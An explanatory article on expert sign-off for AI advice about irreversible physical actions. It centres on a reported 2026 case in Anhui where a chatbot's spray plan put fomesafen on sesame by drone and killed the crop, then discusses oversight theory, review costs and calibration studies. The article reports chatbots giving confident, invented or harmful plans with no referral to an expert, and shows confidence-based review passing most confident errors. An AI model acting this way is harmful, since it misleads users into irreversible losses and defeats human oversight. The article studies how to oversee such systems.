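# Expert Review of AI Advice on Irreversible Physical Actions, in Farming and Similar Fields

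## A lost sesame crop and the terms needed to discuss it

Expert review of AI advice means that a qualified person checks what an AI system recommends before anyone acts on it. The check matters most for physical actions that cannot be undone, such as spraying a crop, dosing an animal or pouring a foundation. Chatbots now give advice on all of these, and some users follow it without asking anyone else. Farming is useful for studying review because pesticide law in several places already requires a licensed person's signature before a farmer may buy or use certain products. It also provides a well-reported example of what can happen when nobody reviews the advice.

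### The Chuzhou case

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in Chuzhou, Anhui province, China, sprayed his sesame with a mixture that a chatbot had proposed. He lost 150 mu of seedlings (10 hectares, or about 25 acres). Most public information about the case comes from the Chinese news service Litchi News, whose reporter read Wu's chat log. The Litchi News text appeared in a Guangdong newspaper on 1 August, as 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), and on a regional news portal two days later, as 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

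Wu told the reporter that he had started using the software a little over a year earlier and asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilise. The answers had been fairly sound, and he went from half doubting them to following them completely. *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, in the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, gives the order of his questions on 10 July. He asked first about weeds in his rice paddy, then about clearing weeds and insects from the sesame in one go, and then said he wanted to use a drone. The chatbot generated a "full plan" for treating a hundred mu of sesame from the air with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu mixed the products and sprayed the entire field.

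The seedlings were failing by the day after the spraying. Wu said the weeds and the crop both died, the crop faster. Asia Business Daily and The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026), a Malaysian summary of the Chinese-language press, both put the loss at around 150,000 yuan. That comes to 1,000 yuan a mu. Neither outlet explains the basis for the figure, and the Litchi News text gives no figure.

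The top of the chat had a warning in small type that AI output might contain errors and that users should verify it. Wu had never noticed it. He said that one word of caution attached to the plan itself would have stopped him, which is plausible, but it can't be tested. Even if he had read the warning, it would have been weak, because it was about AI output in general and didn't mention sesame or any herbicide. It would have given him no more reason to doubt this plan than the sound answers he had already followed.

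When Wu asked the chatbot for an explanation, it identified one of the two herbicides, fomesafen, as the cause. The system could therefore produce the relevant fact, at least when asked about a dead crop. A customer service worker told Litchi News that the software had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet, and that the company would look for the source of the error. Staff logged Wu's loss. On 2 August, the news programme of Anhui's satellite channel reported no further result, in 安徽视讯's *ai支招除草致150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

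It remains uncertain which chatbot was involved. *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), in which the Guizhou television account 百姓关注 relayed the Anhui programme's follow-up, names ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists the product and model as not publicly confirmed, which is the safer position.

### Where a check could have stood

Wu could have asked an expert. Staff at 12316, Anhui's farm advice hotline, told the Anhui programme that the hotline's specialists answer questions about choosing pesticides. According to the follow-up relayed by 百姓关注, townships also have technicians who visit fields to look at the seedlings and soil, and county plant-protection offices take the harder cases. A call before or after the chatbot's answer would have let someone who knew the crop check the plan.

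The company behind the chatbot could have checked even earlier, by comparing each product in the plan with the crops on which the authorities permit it before the chatbot displayed the plan. The seller could also have checked at the time of purchase. A pesticide dealer near Wu told the Litchi News reporter that fomesafen was a soybean herbicide and must not be used on sesame, so the knowledge existed locally and in the trade. The report does not say where Wu bought his supplies or whether the seller asked what he was growing. The label on the container provided another chance to check after the purchase.

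The last opportunity to prevent the loss came in the field, where Wu could have sprayed a strip a few metres wide and waited. Because the damage showed by the next day, a trial strip would probably have saved nearly all of the crop, although this test fails with herbicides that take weeks to act. Instead, the drone sprayed the whole field, after which experts could only explain the loss.

### Why the mixture killed the crop

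A herbicide sprayed over a growing crop has to kill the weeds and spare the crop. This works only if the plants differ in some way that changes the chemical's effect on them. The broadest difference is between grasses, such as rice, maize and sorghum, and broadleaf plants, such as soybean and sesame.

Wu's plan combined two herbicides, one for grasses and one for broadleaf weeds. Haloxyfop-P-methyl kills grasses by blocking ACCase, an enzyme that plants need to make fatty acids. Most broadleaf plants have a form of the enzyme that the chemical barely affects, so it made sense to use it on sesame, a broadleaf crop. Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds by blocking PPO, an enzyme that plants use to make chlorophyll. An unfinished pigment then builds up in the leaf, and in sunlight it generates reactive oxygen that breaks open the cells. HRAC (2024), the industry committee that classifies herbicides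 by how they kill, lists ACCase inhibitors as group 1 and PPO inhibitors as group 14. Soybean survives fomesafen because it breaks the chemical down quickly. Sesame seedlings have much less of this protection.

The timing fits this explanation. Fomesafen can scorch leaves within a day or so in strong light, while haloxyfop usually takes a week or more to show an effect. According to The Star, agricultural technicians who later inspected the fields also blamed fomesafen. No account mentions a laboratory test, but the chemistry, the speed of the damage and the technicians' assessment all suggest that fomesafen was the cause.

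Local sources differed on how far the prohibition goes. The dealer said fomesafen was only for soybean fields. A technician told Litchi News that it could be used on some other crops if the operator aimed the spray at the weeds and never covered the whole field. 安徽视讯 said it was forbidden on sesame. The difference hardly mattered for Wu, because he had asked for a drone, and a drone spraying a whole field from above wets both crop and weeds. That ruled out the only method the technician would have allowed on a crop other than soybean. The fault therefore lay in the combination of product, crop and method, and a reviewer who checked only the list of chemicals could have missed part of it.

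The question was also hard to answer well. In a survey of China's main sesame areas, *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议* (刘, 赵 and colleagues, 2024) recorded 86 weed species and 15 herbicides in use. It found that growers commonly had trouble controlling broadleaf weeds, and attributed this partly to a serious shortage of usable products. A competent adviser might well have told Wu that no good spray existed for what he wanted, an answer that a "full plan" excludes.

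Much of the English-language coverage garbles the chemical names, which makes the error hard to follow. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* is based on a machine translation of a Taiwanese report and uses names that belong to no product. The Chinese names in the chat log identify the chemicals, and Asia Business Daily identifies the same ones.

| Name in the chat log | English name | Purpose | Name in Tom's Hardware |
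|---|---|---|---|
| 高效氟吡甲禾灵 | haloxyfop-P-methyl | kills grasses | "high-efficiency flupyrimethalin" |
| 氟磺胺草醚 | fomesafen | kills broadleaf plants | "flusulfasulfaether" |
| 噻虫嗪 | thiamethoxam | kills insects | "thiamethoxazine" |
| 甲维盐 | emamectin benzoate | kills insects | "methyl salt" |

The technology site TechSpot then explained "flusulfasulfaether" as flufenacet, a different herbicide, so anyone who looked up flufenacet to find out what had gone wrong would have read about the wrong chemical. The field's size was also misreported. A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), turns 150 mu into 150 acres, about six times the real area.

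### A customer who asked first

An American case has the same error in reverse. The Whitetail Institute sells seed and herbicides. *You Can’t Always Listen to A.I. for Recommendations*, by its agronomist, Tredaway, describes a customer who asked an AI program whether he could spray the institute's herbicide Arrest Maxx on a planting of its Sorghum Select. The program's answer was that he could spray right away, because sorghum becomes tolerant once it has four or more true leaves, a waxy cuticle and a stem thicker than a pencil lead.

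Arrest Maxx is a graminicide, a herbicide made to kill grasses, and sorghum is a grass. Tredaway says that the product kills sorghum at any stage of growth and that the customer would have lost the whole plot. The leaf count and stem width described a threshold that does not exist, and they made the answer more convincing because a grower could measure his plants against them.

The customer contacted the company before he sprayed, and kept his sorghum. This account comes from the seller's own page, and a company that employs agronomists has an interest in telling customers to consult them. Tredaway names neither the customer nor the AI program, so nobody outside the company can confirm the exchange. But the agronomy does not depend on her word, because a herbicide for killing grasses is clearly dangerous to a grass crop like sorghum. Wu also had access to expert help, through the hotline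 and the township technicians in Anhui, but only the customer sought it before spraying.

Two anecdotes can show how harm happens, but not how often. A chatbot's good answers do not make the news, and Wu himself had received them for a year. Most near misses also go unreported, and the sorghum case is public only because a company saw some value in publishing it. Some damage probably goes unrecognised, since a farmer with a thin stand of seedlings may blame the weather. The number of articles does not show how common harm is either, because dozens can repeat one reporter's work.

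Doubao also had 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026, according to a Chinese financial commentary, 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026). If only one in ten thousand of them asked it about pesticides, that would be some 38,000 people a month. One ruined field is consistent with a tiny error rate, but also with a high one if reporters seldom hear about the errors. Estimating the rate requires testing Doubao on questions with known answers.

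### Terms

*Advice* is a recommendation, a *decision* is a person's choice whether to follow it, and an *action* is the physical step that results. In Chuzhou the advice was the plan in the chat, the decision was Wu's, and the action was the drone flight. People often confuse the three when they say an AI "destroyed" a crop. Separating them shows where a check can go. A rule can require someone's approval before the AI gives the advice, or only before the action.

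An *irreversible action* is one whose harm nobody can undo, or not within the time that matters. Wrong advice can be corrected before anyone acts on it, but once the grower has sprayed, the most they can do is sow again, if enough of the season remains and the soil allows it. Some herbicides persist in the soil. *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, from the agriculture department of Heilongjiang (黑龙江省农业农村厅) in China's far north-east, advises against planting maize, rice, sunflowers, potatoes, vegetables and several other crops within a year of a high dose of fomesafen. This guidance shows that one spraying can limit what a farmer plants the following year, though it may not apply to Wu's field, because sesame is not on the list, Anhui is much warmer, and the news accounts do not give his dose.

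*Expert sign-off* is a qualified, named person's recorded approval, without which the advice or action may not proceed. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Tredaway was qualified and named, and she gave the right answer, but the sorghum customer did not need her approval. He could have sprayed without asking her, or asked and then ignored her answer. He got a second opinion, which is also what the Anhui hotline offers.

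*Pesticide registration* is official permission to sell a product for named crops, at doses printed on its *label*. Checking a plan against the label, for example to see whether sesame is a listed crop, takes little expertise. Other questions require judgement, such as whether an operator could safely aim a product at weeds between the rows, or whether the weeds justify spraying at all.

An *agronomist* is a specialist in crops and soils, whom some jurisdictions license. An *extension officer* is a public adviser who brings agricultural knowledge to farmers. In Anhui, township technicians do this work. Extension services support some 570 million small-scale farmers worldwide but often suffer from weak institutions and inadequate reach, according to Koo's *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, written for the agricultural research network CGIAR. That shortage is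 part of the appeal of a chatbot that answers at any hour, and it also limits how much advice human experts could review.

The *provider* of an AI system is the person or organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that uses it under their own authority. A cooperative that offered its members a software company's chatbot would be a deployer, and it could have its own agronomist review answers before they reached farmers. Wu used a general chatbot directly, with no such organisation between him and the provider, so he was both the deployer and the person who carried out the advice. According to 财通社, Doubao's user agreement leaves users to bear the consequences of acting on its output.

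## What makes human oversight meaningful

Meaningful oversight requires the power to stop an action, which neither the Anhui hotline nor the Whitetail Institute's agronomist had. The reviewer also has to know enough to see the danger, pay attention, and be willing to act.

### Gates and vetoes

Writers on AI often use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. "Human in the loop" can mean a worker who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two positions by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if no output can take effect without their contribution, and on the loop if the output takes effect by default but they can prevent, change or override it. In plainer terms, the person in the loop holds an *approval gate* and the person on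 the loop holds a *veto*.

Suppose a farm cooperative's chatbot writes spray plans and sends them to a drone contractor. The cooperative's agronomist has a gate if the contractor cannot fly until she signs the plan, and a veto if the contractor flies at six the next morning unless she objects overnight. Baum and Laux argue that the person plays a different kind of causal role in each arrangement, whereas an influential scale of automation from 2000 places the two on neighbouring steps, as if they differed only in how much authority the machine has.

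The difference between a gate and a veto matters most when the reviewer does nothing, because she is ill, has no phone signal or has sixty other plans to read. The drone then stays on the ground if there is a gate, but flies if there is only a veto. A gate is therefore safer for an irreversible action, but it can delay the work longer than a farmer can wait. *直播稻田杂草植保无人机飞防技术规程* (2026), a draft standard for spraying weeds in direct-seeded rice by drone in Jiangsu province, notes that the right time to spray depends on the weeds, the seedlings, the weather and the soil moisture, and that the window is short. A plan that waits several days for a signature may be useless by then, so everyone involved has a reason to want the signature quickly.

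Baum and Laux hold that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine". If the agronomist approves every plan within seconds without reading it, she still holds a gate, because the drone cannot fly without her approval. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the gate's existence whether anyone checked the plan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. That seems right for a reviewer who is reliably present. The argument is weaker where reviewers are scarce, because a plan goes ahead if the person with the veto is absent.

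Whether someone holds a gate also depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses the route itself unless the driver overrides it. The driver holds a gate over lane changes and a veto over the route. The agronomist's signature is a gate on flights that the cooperative arranges. But a member who gets the same plan from a general chatbot and already has the herbicides can spray without that signature. A rule that requires sign-off therefore has to name the step that cannot go ahead without it.

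### Why review after spraying comes too late

A gate comes before the effect by definition, but a person can use a veto at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish intervention while the system is operating (*synchronous*), periodic review afterwards (*asynchronous*) and limits set in advance (*anticipatory*).

A drone pilot with a stop button can save whatever part of the field the drone has not yet sprayed, but only if he knows that something is wrong. In Chuzhou the seedlings began to fail the day after the spraying, so anyone watching the flight would have seen a healthy crop and a drone working normally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that this kind of monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. A pilot gets such a signal when the drone drifts over a neighbour's field, but not when the tank holds the wrong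 herbicide.

Someone who reviews a decision afterwards, by reading the day's logs or inspecting the field the next morning, has better evidence than someone who checks it beforehand, but can only change how the system behaves in future. In Wu's case, even a prompt review would have come after the herbicide was already in the leaves. It could still have protected the next farmer who asked about sesame, so it is worth doing, but it cannot replace a check before the flight.

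Limits set in advance can also save the first crop. The cooperative could forbid any plan that puts fomesafen on sesame, and the rule would work even with nobody watching. But somebody has to foresee the error. Baum and Laux count such limits as human involvement only if the person can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits. Otherwise, they consider the limits part of the system's design.

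Reviewing a plan before anyone acts on it matters more than reviewing it quickly. If the cooperative holds every plan until the agronomist has read the day's batch in the evening, her review is hours late but still comes before any spraying. A trial strip works on the same principle because it can reveal damage while most of the field is still untouched.

### Four conditions, applied to an agronomist in an office

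Effective oversight takes more than putting a reviewer in the right place. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to examine what else is necessary. It treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms and takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It proposes four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

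Suppose the Chuzhou plan reaches the cooperative's agronomist, who is in an office in the county town and has never seen the field. Her screen shows the plan, the crop and the area, with one button to approve and one to refuse.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the outcome. The reviewer has it if the contractor stays on the ground when she refuses. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that the workplace ignores. Her refusal would be a pseudo-option if the manager sent refused plans to a more obliging colleague. An option that has drawbacks is still real, so she keeps her causal power even if refusing means that the farmer loses a day. Powerlessness may also affect how reviewers see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice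 felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. This does not show that they would have reviewed less well.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the risk and what would reduce it. Working from an office limits the reviewer most here, though less than one might expect. The fatal error in the Chuzhou plan was visible in the written plan, which named sesame, fomesafen and a drone. An agronomist who knew herbicides well could have rejected it without visiting the field.

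Other errors don't show on the reviewer's screen. She cannot see which weeds are growing, how large the seedlings are or whether the soil is dry. She also cannot see what the farmer sprayed in earlier years or wants to sow next, which matters with some herbicides. The Heilongjiang Department of Agriculture and Rural Affairs advises growers to wait four years after using imazethapyr, a persistent herbicide, before they plant sugar beet or flax. Growers who raise vegetable seedlings under cover and do not know what has been applied to their soil should first test it by growing seedlings in it indoors. A reviewer could ask for the same kind of test when records are missing. She could also ask the farmer for photographs or send a township technician to look. Her screen only lets her approve or refuse a plan, so it needs a third button for plans she cannot judge remotely.

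*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) raises a deeper objection to relying on her, though its subject is policing. When a narrow tool produces a risk score, the human reviewer adds context that the tool lacks. A general-purpose model produces the whole analysis, so a reviewer can find its errors only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out. Doing that leaves the reviewer little use for the model, but a reviewer who can't do it isn't really checking the analysis.

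For spray plans, the objection is about half right. Looking up whether a label lists sesame takes far less work than writing a plan. But to decide whether the field needs spraying at all, the agronomist has to make her own diagnosis, and seeing a finished plan first can sway it. As a partial remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss having reviewers form their own view of a case before they see the system's output. That works only if she has a source of facts other than the system. If everything she knows about the field comes from the chatbot's summary, she will tend to repeat its mistakes.

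*Self-control*, in this account, means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The workshops collected ideas for better interfaces and did not measure how many errors people caught. The agronomist would face the same problem if she had a hundred plans to read before evening, and giving each the same few seconds would probably be a poor use of her time.

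*Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests, such as the farmer's need to control weeds. An agronomist has a reason to approve plans if her employer sells the herbicides, and a reason not to look closely if it counts how many plans she reviews per hour. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify their conduct may make reviewers more careful, but that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through to avoid the paperwork. The cooperative could avoid that bias by asking for a short reason for approvals as well as refusals.

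Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are enough to make a person morally responsible. On this view, an agronomist who lacks the facts is not responsible for preventing harm she could not foresee. One could still blame her for signing a plan she knew she couldn't judge. Her employer has her signature but no effective reviewer. The conditions are useful for identifying such arrangements, but not for predicting how many bad plans she would stop, since they come from conceptual analysis and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting.

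### The system around the reviewer

No single reviewer can see everything that might go wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that divides the work into a *task layer*, where people use the AI system to get something done, and an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. In the cooperative, the task layer contains the chatbot, the farmer, the drone contractor and the spraying schedule. The oversight layer contains the agronomist, the software on her screen, the time she has for each plan and the people she can call.

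Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three. The table applies their division to the cooperative.

| Kind of oversight | Who might do it | What they watch | What they can do | Can it save the crop in question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the agronomist | each plan, with facts about the field | refuse it, change it or ask for a visit | yes, if she acts before the flight |
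| Systemic | a senior agronomist and the software's developers | refusals and reports of crop damage over weeks or months | restrict products, correct the software, retrain staff | no, only later crops |
| Compliance | a compliance officer or inspector | records, audits and serious incidents | order changes or suspend the service | rarely |

The overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Monitoring can fail in several ways, which Sterz and colleagues group under epistemic access. The relevant information may be unavailable, or the overseer may not notice it or may misread it. If nobody has recorded the size of the seedlings, the agronomist needs a photograph. If the photograph takes three menus to reach, she needs a better interface. If she looks at it and misjudges the growth stage, she needs training. Intervention can also fail, for example if she orders a field visit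 but the only technician isn't free until after the spraying window has closed.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. This didn't happen with the Chuzhou chatbot, which produced a full plan when it should have referred the question to someone else. In *error detection*, the person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it, which would have been enough to save Wu's sesame. *Synergy* requires the person to override bad outputs and rely on good ones well enough that person and system together do better than either could alone. An agronomist who refused every plan would stop every error but wouldn't achieve synergy, because farmers would get no usable advice.

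The group tested its own framework on paper, using cases from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. The same could happen in farming if the agronomist assumed that the dealer had checked the label, and the dealer assumed that her signature had settled the matter. The group did not measure whether the framework reduced harm. Baum is also an author of all three main sources for this account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

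### Is the farmer the human in the loop?

In Chuzhou, Wu alone decided whether to follow the chatbot's advice in the field. Whether he counts as the human in the loop matters, because the provider of almost any chatbot can say that a human makes the final decision.

There is a good case that he counts. The plan could not affect the sesame unless Wu mixed the chemicals and had them sprayed, so by Baum and Laux's definition he held a gate over the spraying, and his causal power was complete. He also wanted the crop to live more than any official or agronomist could, and he could walk out and look at it. A farmer usually knows much that the agronomist in the office does not, such as the state of the weeds and the history of the field.

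A user can reasonably be an overseer too. In one case that Gaube and colleagues examined, an automated system delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. The patient is both its user and its main real-time overseer, since nobody else is there in the middle of the night. The patient has the authority to override the system or switch it off, even though too much insulin can cause seizures.

The case against starts from the safeguards that patient has and Wu lacked. The patient's clinical team prescribes and configures the system, and its manufacturer provides initial training. Alarms grow louder as danger approaches. If the readings look wrong, the patient can compare them with physical symptoms or a finger-prick test, and clinicians review the accumulated data every few months. Wu had only a line of small type. He could not have learned anything about fomesafen by inspecting his sesame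 before the flight, so his knowledge of the field did not help him find the error. He needed to know about the herbicide, and he had asked the chatbot because he didn't.

Gaube and colleagues say that an organisation has to designate and train people for oversight. Baum and Laux likewise reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene. Nobody had prepared Wu, and he had stopped checking because the answers had been sound for a year. Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for this effect of a system that usually works.

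Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find the same pattern in software agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and ask the user for permission along the way. Developers tell users to review and double-check, but give them almost none of the means to do it well. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers who have the expertise to evaluate the output and do not benefit from its approval. Wu clearly lacked that expertise. Whether he stood to benefit is less clear. He had more to lose than anyone from a bad plan, but he also wanted the weeds and insects gone in one pass, which gave him a reason to like a plan that promised it. A farmer's self-interest gives even less protection to a neighbour whose crop lies downwind.

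Both answers are correct because the questions are different. Wu was in the loop for the spraying, but he was not an effective overseer of the advice. On Baum and Laux's account, a process can depend on a human at every step and still have no real oversight. A provider's statement that "a human decides" may therefore be true without giving any reason to think the advice is safe.

A farmer can do better by asking an expert first, as the sorghum customer did. In the cooperative, the farmer could also supply photographs and field history, and could still call off the flight if something looked wrong on the day. The agronomist would supply the knowledge of herbicides and decide whether to approve the flight.

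## Choosing which outputs need an expert's approval

The cooperative's agronomist cannot review everything its chatbot writes, and most of it does not need her review. A member probably loses nothing from a wrong answer about when sesame flowers, but can lose the whole crop from a wrong answer about what to spray on it. A sign-off rule has to separate these two kinds of question before anyone knows which answers are wrong.

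### When review is worth its cost

Review prevents a loss only if the advice is seriously wrong, the reviewer notices, and the farmer would otherwise have followed it. It costs something on every plan, including the good ones. On average, it pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R* + *D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the advice is seriously wrong |
| *c* | catch rate |
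| *L* | loss if the farmer follows wrong advice |
| *R* | cost of the review |
| *D* | cost of the delay |
| *f* | chance that the reviewer blocks good advice |
| *W* | cost of blocking good advice |

The left side is the average loss that review prevents. The right side adds up the reviewer's time, the wait for her answer and the good plans she refuses.

In an invented example, a review costs $30 and the delay costs $100. A bad plan destroys a crop worth $20,000, which is close to the reported loss in Chuzhou. The agronomist catches 70% of bad plans and never blocks a good one. Each review then costs $130 in total and saves an average of $14,000 when the plan is bad. Review therefore saves money on average if more than about 0.9% of plans ($130 / $14,000), or one in 108, are seriously wrong.

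| Action | *L* | *c* | Review pays if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | $20,000 | 0.7 | 0.9% |
| Irreversible | $20,000 | 0.2 | 3.3% |
| Reversible | $200 | 0.7 | 93% |
| Reversible | $200 | 0.2 | never |

In the last row, review would save only $40 even if every plan were wrong. A poor watering schedule that the farmer can correct the next day might belong in the bottom half of the table. The size of the loss matters more here than the quality of the reviewer. *L* stays high when an action is irreversible, because the farmer can't recover any of the loss after discovering the mistake.

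The farmer can sometimes lower *L* instead of paying for a review. If he first sprays a trial strip covering 2% of the field, and the strip reliably shows the damage, a bad plan costs him $400 and the threshold rises from 0.9% to 46%. If the herbicide acts slowly, the damage appears too late for the trial to help, and *L* stays at $20,000.

The other terms can also change the answer. If a held plan misses the spraying window and the delay costs $1,000, the threshold rises from 0.9% to 7.4%. If instead the agronomist refuses one good plan in twenty, and each refusal costs $2,000 in uncontrolled weeds, it rises to 1.6%. A cooperative can estimate most of these costs from its own accounts, but it has to measure the catch rate.

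### What the formula leaves out

Here, *L* is only the farmer's own loss. Herbicide can also drift onto a neighbour's crop or wash into a stream, and the farmer's accounts don't include that damage. If such harm adds $10,000 to the damage from a bad plan, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.9% to 0.6%. A farmer who considered only his own crop would therefore skip some reviews that are worthwhile once harm to others is counted. Harm to a drinking-water well is hard to price, so a rule may reasonably require review there without any calculation.

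The formula also uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $20,000 as equal to a certain loss of $200. A household with $10,000 in savings can absorb a $200 loss, but a $20,000 loss might force it to sell land. It therefore has good reason to pay more for review than the average loss would justify, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

A chatbot may also repeat the same error. If it recommends fomesafen for one member's sesame, it may recommend it to fifty others in the same week. Catching the first plan can then save far more than one crop, provided the cooperative corrects the software or warns the other members.

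Finally, the formula treats each review as separate, although all the reviews draw on the same person's attention. Suppose that adding many low-stakes questions to the agronomist's queue cuts her catch rate from 0.7 to 0.2. She would then stop fewer of the plans that can destroy a crop. When her queue is full, an output that passes the formula on its own may still not be worth sending to her.

### What can trigger a review

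Nobody knows the exact value of *p* or *L* when the chatbot produces an answer, so a rule has to rely on something the software or the farmer can observe at that moment.

The simplest way to trigger expert review is a list of hazardous acts, such as Quebec's list of pesticides that require an agronomist's signature. The farmer, the seller and an inspector can all check whether an act is on the list, and nobody has to estimate an error rate. But hazardous acts missing from the list don't trigger review. A list of the pesticides most poisonous to people might miss both fomesafen and Arrest Maxx, since the danger in the sesame and sorghum cases was to the crop. Listing "any herbicide sprayed over a growing crop" would cover both, but it would also send the agronomist a lot of routine work.

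The size of the treated area is a rough guide to the loss. In the invented example, a $20,000 loss over Wu's ten hectares comes to $2,000 a hectare. If 1% of plans are seriously wrong and the agronomist catches 70% of them, review saves more than it costs for areas above about nine hectares. Under that threshold, a farmer asking about one hectare would never get a review, even if that hectare was all he had. Area also doesn't account for what lies next to the field, and a user could avoid the rule by asking about one corner at a time.

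Unfamiliar advice is more likely to be wrong, so the cooperative's software could flag any combination of product, crop and method that its agronomist has never approved. That would probably include applying fomesafen to sesame by drone. This requires a record of past approvals, which a general chatbot doesn't have. The software would also miss a combination that she had approved by mistake, or one that was right before but is wrong in an unusually dry spring.

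Random sampling protects few crops directly, because if the agronomist reads 5% of plans, she never sees 95% of the bad ones. It is useful because it finds errors in outputs that no other trigger flags, which lets the cooperative estimate *p*. Suppose she catches 70% of errors and the cooperative wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.9% threshold. She would have to read about 460 randomly chosen plans without finding a serious error. At $30 each, that costs $13,800. She can read them after the spraying, so the review doesn't delay it.

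| Trigger | What it estimates | Would it have flagged the Chuzhou plan? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of hazardous acts | the loss | yes, if it covers herbicides sprayed over a crop | misses whatever it omits |
| Area treated | the loss | yes, with a nine-hectare limit | neglects small farms and neighbours |
| Novelty | the chance of error | probably, given a record of approvals | passes repeated mistakes |
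| Stated confidence | the chance of error | unknown, as no account reports a figure | passes confident errors |
| Random sampling | the overall error rate | only by luck | leaves most plans unread |

### Why stated confidence is a poor filter

Asking the model how sure it is takes very little effort and seems to measure *p* directly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) suggests that a system could send a question to a human when the model reports that it may be wrong. This works only if the model's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

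If the agronomist reviews only answers with a stated confidence below 90%, every error at or above that level goes straight to the farmer. This reduces her workload, but it is safe only if such errors are rare.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on 41 invented finance questions, three times each, and asked them to rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. The harder version of the test mixed the documents containing the answer with irrelevant ones. His published results can be used to calculate how a 90% confidence cut-off would have worked for two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.

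| | GPT-5.6-sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a stated confidence | 123 | 118 |
| Answers below 90, sent for review | 5 | 37 |
| Wrong answers in total | 26 | 23 |
| Wrong answers sent for review | 4 | 14 |
| Share of wrong answers that nobody reviews | 85% | 39% |

The two models were about equally accurate, so a buyer could not have used accuracy to tell which one suited a confidence trigger. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence score in the high nineties, and about 82% of those answers were correct. If a reviewer caught 70% of the errors she saw, she would stop about 11% of GPT-5.6-sol's errors and 43% of Fable 5's.

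These counts come from an automatic grader that marked some correct answers wrong. Across all six models, 72% of the answers it marked wrong in the harder test had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional re-scoring lowered that share to about half, so confident errors were still common.

Calibration varies just as much on other tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. A model that guessed at random among the four options and reported 25% confidence would average 0.1875. Five models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Within each generation, the larger models were better calibrated, which is a concern if a free farming app runs on a small, cheap model.

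A confidence trigger is likely to be least reliable on hard questions like Wu's. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 older models, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were underconfident on easy tests and most overconfident on hard ones. One task asked them to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they put the chance at 34% on average, but they were that close less than 10% of the time. A likely explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

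A model's stated confidence still carries some information. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a model 87 open problems in mathematics. It estimated its chance of success at 62% on average, but solved 10%. When a problem it solved was paired with one it didn't, it had given the solved one the higher score 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 71% is a rough figure because the model solved only about nine problems.

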